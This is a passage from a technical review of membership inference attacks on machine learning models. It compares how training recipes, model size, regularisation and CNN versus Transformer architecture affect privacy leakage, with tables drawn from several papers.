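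Some of these differences may come from the attack itself. Shadow models that used the same learned augmentation policy as the target made LiRA up to five times as effective. But matching the augmentation made the attack worse against the network with all the techniques. Knowing more about the training method could not hurt an ideal attacker, so LiRA probably underestimates leakage from heavily augmented networks. Rahmani and colleagues do not specify how they trained the shadow models for either table.

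### Whether different training sets explain the 100-fold spread

Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the networks in the earlier comparison had different training sets. LiRA's success depends on how hard the members are to learn, so two identical networks could show different leakage if one trained on more unusual images.

This effect is real but looks far too small to produce a factor of 100. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the researchers trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked each in turn. With a training recipe like that of Carlini and colleagues, TPR at 0.1% FPR averaged 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With stronger regularisation, the average was 2.7% and the standard deviation 0.7 points. These standard deviations include variation from both the choice of training half and the randomness of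 training.

Training methods are a more plausible explanation, since they produced a 29-fold difference on a fixed training set. Architecture is also a possible cause. Rahmani and colleagues both fixed the training set and used only ResNet-18s, so differences in architecture could just as well explain why the earlier range was wider than theirs. Their experiment shows how much leakage can vary when the architecture stays the same, but not how much changing it would add.

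### LiRA under realistic conditions

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* mainly tests how well LiRA works on carefully trained models. It compares a standard training recipe with stronger regularisation (more augmentation, dropout or weight decay, depending on the data) and with fine-tuning a pretrained EfficientNet-V2, using 256 shadow models for each setting. The loss ratio in the table is average test loss divided by average training loss, and the gaps are again calculated from the accuracies.

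| Data and training | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 6.3 | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 4.7 | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.7 | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 69.3% | 27.5 | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 11.5 | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6% | 9.2 | 1.84 | 2.37% |
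| Purchase-100, standard | 94.9% | 4.8 | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 93.2% | 3.5 | 1.22 | 0.83% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 98.7% | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.9% | 0.4 | 1.01 | 0.11% |

Regularisation cut LiRA's success on CIFAR-10 almost fourfold and slightly improved test accuracy. An outside attacker would do even worse, because they would have to set the threshold using shadow models and would usually be testing far more non-members than members. If one candidate in ten is a member and the nominal FPR is 0.1%, LiRA's positive predictions are correct 92% of the time for the standard CIFAR-10 networks, 73% for the regularised networks and 37% for the pretrained ones.

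The records that LiRA flags also change when the models are retrained. The researchers repeated the regularised CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seeds. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA flagged 18,132 of the 50,000 images in at least one repetition, but only 2,748 in all twelve. The ranking of images by vulnerability was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between repetitions. A few exposed records can therefore dominate a model's leakage, but which records these are can change with each retraining.

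Across 41 configurations, LiRA's success rose with the loss ratio. The clearest evidence comes from a series of Wide ResNets (WRN-28-2) on CIFAR-10. Seven of them had test accuracies between 93.0% and 93.8%, but their TPRs ranged from 1.2% to 8.5%, broadly rising with their loss ratios, which ranged from 1.4 to 714. The loss ratio can also distinguish models with nearly equal loss gaps. Two of the Wide ResNets had loss gaps of about 0.24, but one had a loss ratio of 239 and a TPR of 8.0%, while the other had a ratio of 18 and a TPR of 4.8%.

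The loss ratio predicts leakage less well across data sets. The standard CIFAR-10 network has seven times the loss ratio of the standard CIFAR-100 network but leaks less. The ratio also becomes very sensitive when training loss is close to zero. Among the Wide ResNets, tripling it from 239 to 714 raised TPR by only half a point. The researchers note that a low ratio may mean only that a model has learned little.

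### A closer comparison of two architectures

In the same experiments, one version of LiRA had a TPR of 9.1% against a ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) and 5.9% against a WRN-28-2 (about 1.5 million), both with standard training. The models' test accuracies were 93.6% and 93.8%. The paper gives no training accuracy for the Wide ResNet, but its average training loss was 0.0079. A misclassified record has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network got at most 1.1% of its training images wrong. Its gap must therefore be between 5.1 and 6.2 points, close to the ResNet's 6.3.

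The larger network thus leaked about 1.5 times as much at a similar gap. With the stronger regularisation, it leaked nearly three times as much (3.5% against 1.2%), although the gaps may no longer have matched. The two networks differ in depth and layout as well as size, so parameter count may not be the cause. The ResNet also had the higher loss ratio under both recipes (71 against 26, and 1.88 against 1.42), which suggests that it leaked more at least partly because it fitted its training data more closely.

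Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, explain why a model's losses can predict LiRA's success. They analyse Gaussian process regression, in which the model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each record. For a record with true value y, the logarithm of LiRA's ratio is

½ ln(σ²ₒᵤₜ / σ²ᵢₙ) + (y − μₒᵤₜ)² / (2σ²ₒᵤₜ) − (y − μᵢₙ)² / (2σ²ᵢₙ).

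The first term is large when training on the record makes the model much more certain about it. The other two measure how much closer training moves the prediction to the truth, relative to the model's uncertainty. The most exposed members are records that would have had a high loss if the model had not trained on them. Training gives them a low loss, while similar non-members still have high losses.

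An auditor can therefore estimate how many members LiRA would find, without shadow models, by counting the non-members whose loss is higher than almost every member's. Across four data sets and ten image architectures with 270,000 to 86 million parameters, this count predicted LiRA's TPR with a root-mean-square error of 3.6 percentage points. This is accurate enough to identify a badly leaking network, but the error is larger than the 3.2-point difference between the ResNet-18 and the Wide ResNet.

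## Adding parameters in linear regression and neural networks

Neural networks of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, but a linear regression can grow one parameter at a time, and the best attack on it has an exact formula. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) used these properties in *Parameters or Privacy* to prove that, beyond a certain size, adding parameters makes membership easier to infer even while test error falls. A year later, the same group found that a wide neural network can leak less than a narrow one with the same test error. These results are compatible because the papers hold different things fixed, but neither compares models with the same generalisation gap.

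### Fitting every record exactly

A linear regression predicts a record's label, which is a number, by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. The coefficients are the model's parameters. With fewer parameters than training records, the model usually cannot match every label, so it minimises the total squared error. With at least as many parameters as records, it can match them all, which statisticians call interpolation, and a model with more parameters than records is overparameterised.

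An overparameterised regression has infinitely many exact fits. Suppose the only training record has two features, both equal to 1, and a label of 2. Any two coefficients that add to 2 fit it perfectly, such as 1 and 1 or 100 and −98. The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, here 1 and 1. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts with every coefficient at zero.

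Test error peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of records, because the model then needs very large coefficients to fit the noise in the labels. With more parameters, smaller coefficients can fit the same noise, and test error falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

### The best attack without the label

In the model of Tan and colleagues, each record has D independent, normally distributed features. Its label is a weighted sum of all D features plus noise. The weighted sum has variance 1 on average, and the noise has variance σ². The developer has n training records and fits a minimum-norm regression on the first p features, where p is larger than n.

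The attacker is blind, meaning they see a record's features and the model's prediction but not the correct label. They also know n, the training method and the data distribution. This attacker is weaker than the one in Yeom and colleagues' game, who receives the label. Tan and colleagues chose the weaker attacker partly because the label makes the attack trivial, since an interpolating model has zero loss on every member and almost never on non-members.

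As n, p and D grow together, the predictions for both groups follow normal distributions centred on zero. Only their variances differ.

- **Members.** The model reproduces the label exactly, so its predictions vary as much as the labels do. The variance is σ₁² = σ² + ‖x‖²/D, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the record's squared features. For a typical record this is about 1 + σ², regardless of p.
- **Non-members.** The variance is

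σ₀² = (n/p) × [1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D) / (p − n − 1)] × ‖xₚ‖²,

where ‖xₚ‖² is the sum of squares of the p features that the model uses, typically about p. If D is much larger than p, σ₀² is roughly (1 + σ²) / (p/n − 1), which shrinks towards zero as p grows. With many features, a new record has little in common with any training record, so the minimum-norm solution predicts a value close to zero for it.

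When σ₁ is larger than σ₀, a prediction far from zero is evidence of membership. The two bell curves cross at ±α, where

α² = σ₀² σ₁² ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) / (σ₁² − σ₀²),

and the best blind attacker calls a record a member if the prediction lies outside this range. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the advantage is

2 × [Φ(α/σ₀) − Φ(α/σ₁)],

averaged over records. When σ₀ is larger, the roles swap and a prediction close to zero indicates a member.

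### The formula at five sizes

The next table gives the values of these formulas for a typical record with n = 100, D = 3,000 and σ² = 1. Tan and colleagues found that the formula closely matched simulations in this setting. Test error is the mean squared error on new records. The variance of predictions on members is 2 in every row.

| Parameters | Test error | Variance of predictions on non-members | Blind attacker's advantage | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
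|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5.95 | 4.01 | 0.17 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 3.92 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 2.43 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 54% |

With two parameters per record, predictions on members and non-members have almost the same spread, so the blind attacker learns nothing. With 500 parameters, the attacker flags predictions outside ±0.96, which include 50% of members and 17% of non-members. With 3,000, the cut-off is ±0.49, and the attacker flags 73% of members and 6% of non-members.

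Training error is zero in every row, so the loss gap equals the test error. Between 500 and 3,000 parameters, the loss gap falls by about a sixth while the advantage doubles. In this model, adding parameters therefore raises leakage by more than the smaller loss gap lowers it.

In the overparameterised range, larger models have lower test error than smaller ones, but with this much noise none of them beats a rule that always predicts zero, which has an error of 2 here. Even the larger models have therefore learned nothing useful about new records. The formula also covers models that have learned something useful. Without noise, a regression with all 3,000 features and 1,000 training records has a test error of 0.67, against 1 for always predicting zero, and the blind attacker's advantage is 0.26.

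Another limitation is that each parameter added to this model comes with an extra feature of each record, so a larger regression also uses more of the information that makes each record unusual.

### When the attacker knows the label

An attacker who knows the label has an advantage of 1 in every row of the table, so model size can affect this attacker's advantage only when the model is too small to interpolate the training data. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) analyses models with fewer parameters than records, with a separate calculation for each record.

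1. A record's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly its own label pulls the model's prediction for it.
2. Training on the record multiplies the model's error on it by 1 − h.
3. Let H be the squared distance of the record's features from the population average, measured relative to how much the features normally vary. When n − p is large, 1 − h is approximately (n − p) / (n − p + H).
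4. The best attack on the loss therefore flags the record as a member if its loss is below a threshold that depends on the record.

For a typical record, h is about p/n, so errors on members are about 1 − p/n times as large as errors on non-members. This ratio is 0.9 with one parameter for every ten records, 0.5 with one for every two, and 0.1 with nine for every ten. An attacker who uses only the size of the error then has an average advantage of 0.05, 0.32 and 0.80 respectively. The advantage reaches 1 at interpolation, when p reaches n, and stays there as p grows further. Extra parameters therefore help an attacker with the label only up to that point. The blind attacker benefits most from parameters added well beyond it.

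To first order, training on a record lowers its expected loss by 2ε²H / (n − p), where ε is the distance between the record's label and the true regression line. The most exposed records have both unusual features and a label that is hard to predict.

Dorseuil and colleagues tested whether this carries over to deep networks by applying similar formulas to the linear last layer. They ranked training records by the resulting score and checked how many of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA appeared in the top 5% of the ranking. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the top 5% contained 63% of them, compared with 54% when records were ranked by training loss. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-20, the figures were 37% and 24%. The linear theory therefore describes some of what happens in real networks, but these experiments did not vary network size.

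### Why ridge regularisation can increase leakage

Ridge regularisation penalises the sum of squared coefficients, so the model no longer fits every label exactly and its predictions shrink towards zero. Tan and colleagues found that in highly overparameterised regressions, a stronger penalty never reduced the blind attacker's advantage and often increased it. This is surprising because stronger regularisation greatly reduced LiRA's success on CIFAR-10.

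The ridge penalty shrinks predictions on non-members more than predictions on members, which changes the ratio of the two variances that the attack depends on. This is easiest to see when the penalty is very heavy. The prediction is then proportional to the sum, over the training records, of each record's label times its similarity to the query. For a non-member, all n similarities are small and accidental, but a member's sum includes its similarity to itself, which is far larger.

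If D is much larger than p, the ratio of the variances rises from p/n − 1 without a penalty to p/n + 1 with a very heavy one. With five parameters per record, the ratio rises from 4 to 6 and the blind attacker's advantage from 0.32 to 0.41. With thirty per record, the ratio rises from 29 to 31 and the advantage only from 0.67 to 0.68. It is surprising that a heavy penalty increases the advantage, but the effect is small in very large models.

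The penalty has the opposite effect on an attacker who knows the label. Without the penalty, this attacker is never wrong and has an advantage of 1. Under a very heavy penalty, the prediction on a member still leans towards its label, but accidental similarities partly hide the lean, and the advantage falls to about 0.54 with five parameters per record and 0.78 with thirty. The finding that ridge regularisation harms privacy therefore applies only to attackers who lack the label.

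Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing the blind attacker's advantage. A developer can use fewer features, or can keep all of them and add random noise to the predictions on non-members. Both methods increase test error by the same amount. In the setting of the table, reducing the advantage to zero with either method raises test error from 2.00 to 3.93. The noise method also requires the operator to check every query against the training set.

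### Other regression models

To test the result beyond this simple setting, Tan and colleagues retrained models many times with and without a given record and compared histograms of the predictions. They did this for 20 records in each of three settings.

- **Hidden features.** The labels of 200 records depended on 20 hidden features, and the model saw p noisy mixtures of them.
- **Time series.** The model reconstructed a signal made of 1,024 cosine waves from 128 readings without noise. A real example would be a patient's blood glucose, where the attacker wants to know whether the patient visited the hospital at a particular time.
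- **Random ReLU features.** The model passed 5,000 inputs through p random units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. It then fitted a linear regression to the results, using 100 training records.

In all three, the advantage increased with p once the model was sufficiently overparameterised. Only the third is nonlinear in its inputs, and training adjusts only a linear layer in it. However, its inputs stay the same as the model grows, which removes the confound between parameters and features. Tan and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave similarly, since a network that fits its training data exactly must reproduce the noise in members' labels without letting it affect predictions for anyone else.

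### Wider networks that stop training earlier

In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks directly, this time with an attacker who knows the label. They changed only the width of each network, which is the number of units or filters per layer.

| Data set | Network | Training records | Maximum training |
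|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | Two-layer network | 10,000 | 3,000 passes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 25,000 | About 256 passes |
| Multi30K, English-to-German translation | Transformer | 14,500 sentence pairs | 300 passes |

The attacker used shadow models to set a separate loss threshold for each record on CIFAR-10 and Multi30K, and a single threshold for all records on Purchase100.

Tan and colleagues initially stopped training each network when its validation accuracy was highest. Wider networks had lower test error but generally leaked more, as in linear regression. They found the same with support vector machines, another type of classifier, which had up to 1,900 parameters and were trained on 100 or 200 records. *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) also found that attacks on Wide ResNets became reliably more successful as width increased, and Carlini and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 networks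 leaked more.

Tan and colleagues then used early stopping as regularisation, since a network that makes fewer passes over its data has less opportunity to memorise it. At every width, longer training increased the attacker's advantage. It kept rising after test error levelled off, because losses on members continued to fall faster than losses on non-members.

Each network thus traces a curve of test error against leakage as it trains. Tan and colleagues compared these curves and found that, at least at low test errors, wider networks leaked less at the same test error and had lower test error at the same leakage. Wider networks reached a given level of leakage in fewer passes, but Tan and colleagues conclude, without identifying the mechanism, that large networks learn the general structure of the data even faster than they memorise individual records.

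The pattern also appeared with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to provide differential privacy. On CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues tried values of the privacy parameter ε from 1 to 100 with six learning rates, and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both test error and leakage. Wider ResNet-18s again gave better trade-offs between the two.

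### The theory for classifiers

Tan and colleagues reproduced these results mathematically for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability between 0 and 1. Let v be the model's score for a record when it trains without that record. If the record's label is 1, training on it changes the score to the value w that solves

w = v + k × (1 − s(w)),

where s(w) is the probability that corresponds to w, and k measures how strongly a single record can pull the model. Suppose the model would give the correct class a probability of 0.5 without the record. Training on the record raises this to 0.60 if k is 1 and to 0.84 if k is 10.

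For a fixed penalty strength, k grows without limit as the number of parameters per record increases, while scores on non-members shrink towards zero. The attacker's advantage therefore approaches 1, even if the attacker uses a single loss threshold for all records. A developer who keeps adding parameters without increasing the penalty will eventually have a model that reveals the membership of almost every record.

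The developer can avoid this by strengthening the penalty as the model grows. Tan and colleagues show this for data with a few informative features and many weak, uninformative ones. The weak features can fit noise in the training labels without much harm to predictions on new data. With the penalty tuned for the lowest test error, larger models are more accurate but leak more. Across the full range of penalties, however, larger models offer better combinations of accuracy and privacy.

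### Limits of the benefit

The benefit of width depends on what the developer optimises. If they train every network to its best validation accuracy, as is common, the wider ones will leak more. The benefit also appears only at sufficiently low test errors, and Tan and colleagues warn that other regularisers may not produce it.

The evidence on the most exposed records is limited. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison using the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate and again found that wider networks did better. However, they used a single loss threshold for all records rather than LiRA, and a single threshold finds few members at low false-positive rates.

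Reducing leakage through regularisation can also greatly lower accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports results for one network at several regularisation strengths. The original network had a test accuracy of 87.9% and an attack advantage of 0.22. A strength of 0.001 raised accuracy to 89.6% but reduced the advantage only to 0.21. A strength of 0.005 cut the advantage to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 59.7%. Regularisation that improves accuracy may therefore do little to reduce leakage.

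### What each comparison holds fixed

The apparent conflict between the two papers comes down to what stays the same as the model grows.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, blind attacker | Exact fit to the training data | More leakage beyond two parameters per record |
| Networks at their best validation accuracy | Stopping rule | Lower test error, more leakage |
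| Networks stopped at a chosen test error | Test error | Less leakage |
| Networks stopped at a chosen advantage | Leakage | Lower test error |

None of these comparisons holds the generalisation gap constant. Two networks with the same test error can have different training errors, and a wide network stopped early in training may leak less because it has fitted its training data less closely. Its gap would then also be smaller, so the rule of thumb that a smaller gap means less leakage could explain the result. To isolate the effect of width, an experiment would have to match both training and test accuracy, and preferably the losses too.

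Linear regression comes closer to isolating the effect of model size, because training error is always zero and leakage rises while the loss gap falls. But this result applies only to blind attackers, who don't use the correct label, whereas most of the attacks on neural networks discussed so far do use it.

### Results in which size has little effect

In some theories, the number of parameters barely affects leakage. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* predicts that its attack works equally well at any width. The attack's guarantee relies on the data having many dimensions, and widening a network does not change the data. In tests on two-layer networks, the share of training records whose outputs lay on the margin stayed essentially the same as the hidden layer grew, and the share of test records that reached it stayed negligible. Similarly, in linear regression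 with a known label, leakage is at its maximum once the model fits every member.

*Initialization Matters* (2023) derives upper limits on leakage for networks trained with added noise. The effect of width and depth on these limits depends on the scheme for setting the starting weights. For a simplified, linearised network, the limits become tighter with depth under two common schemes, LeCun and Xavier initialisation. An upper limit can be far above the actual leakage, so a tighter one does not prove that deeper networks leak less.

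Extra parameters also need not increase the test error that a formal privacy guarantee adds. *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) studies regression on random features under differential privacy. Its bound on this added error does not depend on the number of parameters, provided that the model is large enough and the number of records lies within a certain range relative to the input dimension. The bound shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, even under a strong privacy requirement.

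## Convolutional networks and Transformers of equal size

Another way to test the effect of architecture is to change the design while keeping the number of parameters roughly fixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* and found that Transformers leak more than convolutional networks of similar size and accuracy. Most of their measurements support this finding. They also claim that attention is a main cause, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because the network that leaked most under the same attack on CIFAR-10 doesn't use attention.

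### How each kind of network processes an image

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels and uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect an edge wherever one occurs. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so the area of the image that each unit depends on, called its receptive field, grows with each layer.

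A vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its attention layers then combine information from different patches. From each vector, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares a patch's query with the keys of other patches, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v,

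where d is the length of the keys. These weights depend on the image, whereas a convolution's weights are the same for every image. In the original vision Transformer, every attention layer covers all the patches. A Swin Transformer limits each attention layer to the patches within a small window and shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can spread.

### Matching size, training recipe and accuracy

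Zhang and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with Transformers that were 15–17% larger. They paired ResNet-50 (23.5 million parameters) with Swin-T (27.5 million), and ResNet-101 (42.5 million) with Swin-S (48.8 million). All four networks trained for 300 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate, weight penalty and augmentation. The augmentation blended pairs of images or pasted part of one image into another. Every network reached more than 99% training accuracy.

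The first was a shadow-model attack that used the class probabilities for each image and whether the prediction was correct. Zhang and colleagues split each data set into four equal parts to train and test the target and shadow models. Each target was therefore trained on only a quarter of the images, which lowered its test accuracy.

The gaps below are based on an assumed training accuracy of 100%, so the true gaps could be up to one percentage point smaller. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs, also in percentage points.

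| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap attack | Shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 17.8 | 58.9% | 63.9% ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 83.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% | 69.0% ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 83.0% | 17.0 | 58.5% | 63.2% ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-S | 82.6% | 17.4 | 58.7% | 64.1% ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 47.1 | 73.6% | 87.4% ± 0.3 |
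| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 56.3% | 43.7 | 71.8% | 93.4% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 53.1% | 46.9 | 73.4% | 86.1% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-S | 56.7% | 43.3 | 71.7% | 93.6% ± 0.4 |

The CIFAR-100 results contradict the rule of thumb. The Transformers have smaller gaps, so a gap attack would do slightly worse on them, yet the shadow-model attack was 6.1 and 7.5 points more accurate on them. On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy differs by 5.2 points for the smaller pair and 0.9 points for the larger pair. The 0.9-point difference is about the same as the variation between runs, so it is little evidence either way.

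Four more networks of similar size to ResNet-50 and Swin-T showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Attack accuracy was 61.2% on EfficientNet-B4 and 62.0% on RegNetX-4.0GF, which are convolutional, compared with 68.1% on MViTv2-T and 67.5% on DaViT-T, which are Transformers. All four had test accuracies between 81.8% and 83.3%.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and Transformers with the same recipe. This avoids a large confound in Nasr and colleagues' comparison of ResNet and DenseNet, which used public networks with different regularisation. But the same settings may not suit both designs equally well. Zhang and colleagues adopted a modern procedure because Transformers need one and applied it to the ResNets too, so their results apply to ResNets trained in the way that suits Transformers.

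### The same networks under LiRA

Zhang and colleagues also ran LiRA, which requires each record to be in the training sets of half the models. The networks used for this attack therefore had more training data than those in the previous table and were more accurate.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.2% ± 0.4 | 60.1% ± 1.6 | 0.645 ± 0.028 | 3.15% ± 0.25 |
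| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 86.3% ± 0.2 | 65.5% ± 0.3 | 0.738 ± 0.003 | 3.68% ± 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 87.1% ± 0.4 | 60.9% ± 0.8 | 0.667 ± 0.011 | 3.33% ± 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-S | 86.4% ± 0.4 | 65.8% ± 0.5 | 0.739 ± 0.005 | 3.75% ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 56.3% ± 0.3 | 85.2% ± 0.1 | 0.943 ± 0.001 | 23.75% ± 2.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 60.0% ± 0.3 | 91.1% ± 0.1 | 0.976 ± 0.000 | 28.52% ± 1.54 |
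| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 56.5% ± 0.4 | 84.8% ± 0.4 | 0.938 ± 0.002 | 21.25% ± 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-S | 59.0% ± 0.3 | 89.8% ± 0.1 | 0.964 ± 0.001 | 31.02% ± 1.74 |

Accuracy and AUC are clearly higher for the Transformer in all four comparisons. The larger pair on CIFAR-10 differs by 4.9 points of accuracy, although the simpler attack barely separated them. The results are less clear on the strict measure, TPR. On CIFAR-10, the differences are about half a point, not much more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 1.2 times as many members in Swin-T as in ResNet-50 and 1.5 times as many in Swin-S as in ResNet-101.

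A ResNet-18 and a much smaller Wide ResNet with similar generalisation gaps also differed by a factor of 1.5. Training choices produced a much larger difference, 29-fold, among ResNet-18s with almost equal gaps.

### Equal gaps but different losses

To check that overfitting was not responsible, Zhang and colleagues plotted attack accuracy against the generalisation gap for both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attack accuracy rose with the gap, but at any given gap it was higher for the Transformers. They also attacked ResNet-50 and Swin-T at different points in training on CIFAR-10, and Swin-T consistently leaked more.

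Here the network that leaked more seems to have fitted its training data less closely, the reverse of several earlier comparisons at similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the losses of both members and non-members cluster near 0 for ResNet-50 and near 0.5 for Swin-T. A loss of 0.5 means the correct class has a probability of about 0.61, so Swin-T can classify almost every training image correctly with only moderate confidence. This is a plausible result of training on blended images.

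If so, a closer fit cannot explain why Swin-T leaks more. The reason may instead be how ResNet-50 behaves on new images. When a network's predictions are nearly certain for both members and non-members, as model A's were in the invented example at the start, an attacker has little to tell them apart by. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much the two groups' losses overlap, so this is a guess.

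### A convolutional network that leaked more than the Transformers

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that has many features of Transformers but not attention. It has 27.8 million parameters, about the same as Swin-T. Zhang and colleagues report that its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.6%. Their shadow-model attack was 74.7% accurate on ConvNeXt-T, compared with 69.0% on Swin-T and 63.9% on ResNet-50.

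Zhang and colleagues describe ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T as vulnerable "at a similar level", but for membership inference the gap between them (5.7 points) is larger than the gap between Swin-T and ResNet-50 (5.2 points). They also write that the difference between ConvNeXt and Swin lies in the attention module. If so, replacing attention with convolution increased leakage. One attack on one data set is not enough to show that attention protects members, but it does show that a network can leak this much without attention.

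The theoretical argument that attention increases leakage is that it gives a network a larger receptive field, which makes the network memorise more and therefore leak more. Zhang and colleagues assume the link between receptive field and memorisation and do not measure it.

Even the first step is doubtful for such small images. In the ResNet-50 they describe, the first convolution covers 7 pixels and the pooling layer extends this to 11. The three 3 × 3 convolutions in the first stage add 8 pixels each, for a total of 35. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so by the end of the first stage a unit can depend on the full width of the image. Central pixels influence it more than distant ones, so the effective receptive field is smaller, but Swin's windows also limit its attention.

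In the final version of the paper, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Zhang and colleagues still named attention as a main factor. In their talk that August, they listed only three "primary causes": fewer activation layers, a first layer that cuts the image into patches, and layer normalisation, all of which ConvNeXt-T has.

### Nearly doubling the parameters

ResNet-101 has 81% more parameters than ResNet-50, and Swin-S has 77% more than Swin-T. The shadow-model attack was less accurate on the larger model in three of the four comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.0 points, and 0.2 points more accurate in the fourth. LiRA's TPR rose very slightly with size for both families on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell by 2.5 points for the ResNets and rose by 2.5 points for the Swins. Any effect of size is too small or too irregular to see in these comparisons.

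Carlini et al. and Tan et al. found more leakage in larger networks, but they mainly made the networks wider. ResNet-101 and Swin-S are deeper than their smaller versions but no wider. In addition, the smaller networks in this study already fitted nearly all their training data, so extra parameters had less room to improve the fit.

These results also make it unlikely that the Transformers leaked more because they were 15–17% larger.

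### Evidence from gradient inversion

Most of the evidence on individual layers comes from gradient inversion, which is a different attack. An attacker who sees a gradient that a participant in federated learning has computed tries to reconstruct the image behind it. The attacker starts with a dummy image x\*, computes its gradient, and adjusts the image repeatedly to reduce

‖∇L(x, y) − ∇L(x\*, y)‖²,

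where x is the real image and y its label. If the two gradients match closely, x\* may look almost identical to x.

Gradient inversion tests how well an image can be reconstructed from the single gradient it produced. An architecture could make this reconstruction easier without making the trained network memorise more about the images.

Zhang and colleagues converted ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in 14 steps and ran gradient inversion on CIFAR-10 images at each step. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstruction before and after the most relevant steps. A lower error means a more successful attack.

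| Change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| Remove activation and pooling after the first layer | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Replace the ReLU activation function with the smoother GELU | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Keep only one activation layer per block | 1.05 | 0.022 |
| Replace batch normalisation with layer normalisation | 0.020 | 0.005 |

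Removing activation layers had the largest effect, cutting the error by 98%. Layer normalisation reduced it by 75%. The evidence for patches is weaker. Zhang and colleagues define a significant change as one that reduces this error by more than half. They include patches among the three significant steps, but the error fell by only 41%, and the standard deviations were 0.52 before the change and 0.44 after it. The steps are cumulative, so the effect of each one may depend on those before it.

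A separate test gave the attacker gradients from only some layers of ViT-B, a vision Transformer. The attack's error was 0.0020 with gradients from the attention layers and 0.0036 with gradients from the ordinary fully connected layers. On Swin-T, the errors were 0.27 and 0.31. These differences are small relative to the spread of the results, and the attack worked far better with gradients from the first few layers alone than with either set.

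The networks also rank differently under the two attacks. Gradient inversion was most successful on Swin-T, with an error of 0.007, followed by ConvNeXt-T with 0.018 and ResNet-50 with 1.5. The membership attack was most successful on ConvNeXt-T. Whatever makes a network more vulnerable to gradient inversion therefore does not necessarily make it leak more membership information.

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller ablation with membership inference itself and found that adding the three designs to a network increased leakage. In a related test, undoing the changes made the attack less successful and hardly affected test accuracy. This is the most relevant evidence for the three designs, though they do not report whether training losses also stayed the same.

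Their explanations are tentative. They suggest that activation layers discard information, so having fewer of them preserves more, and that non-overlapping patches are easier to learn from. They also point out that layer normalisation's learned scale and shift parameters can overfit, but batch normalisation normally has such parameters too, so having them cannot by itself explain the difference.

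### A 2026 benchmark with and without pretraining

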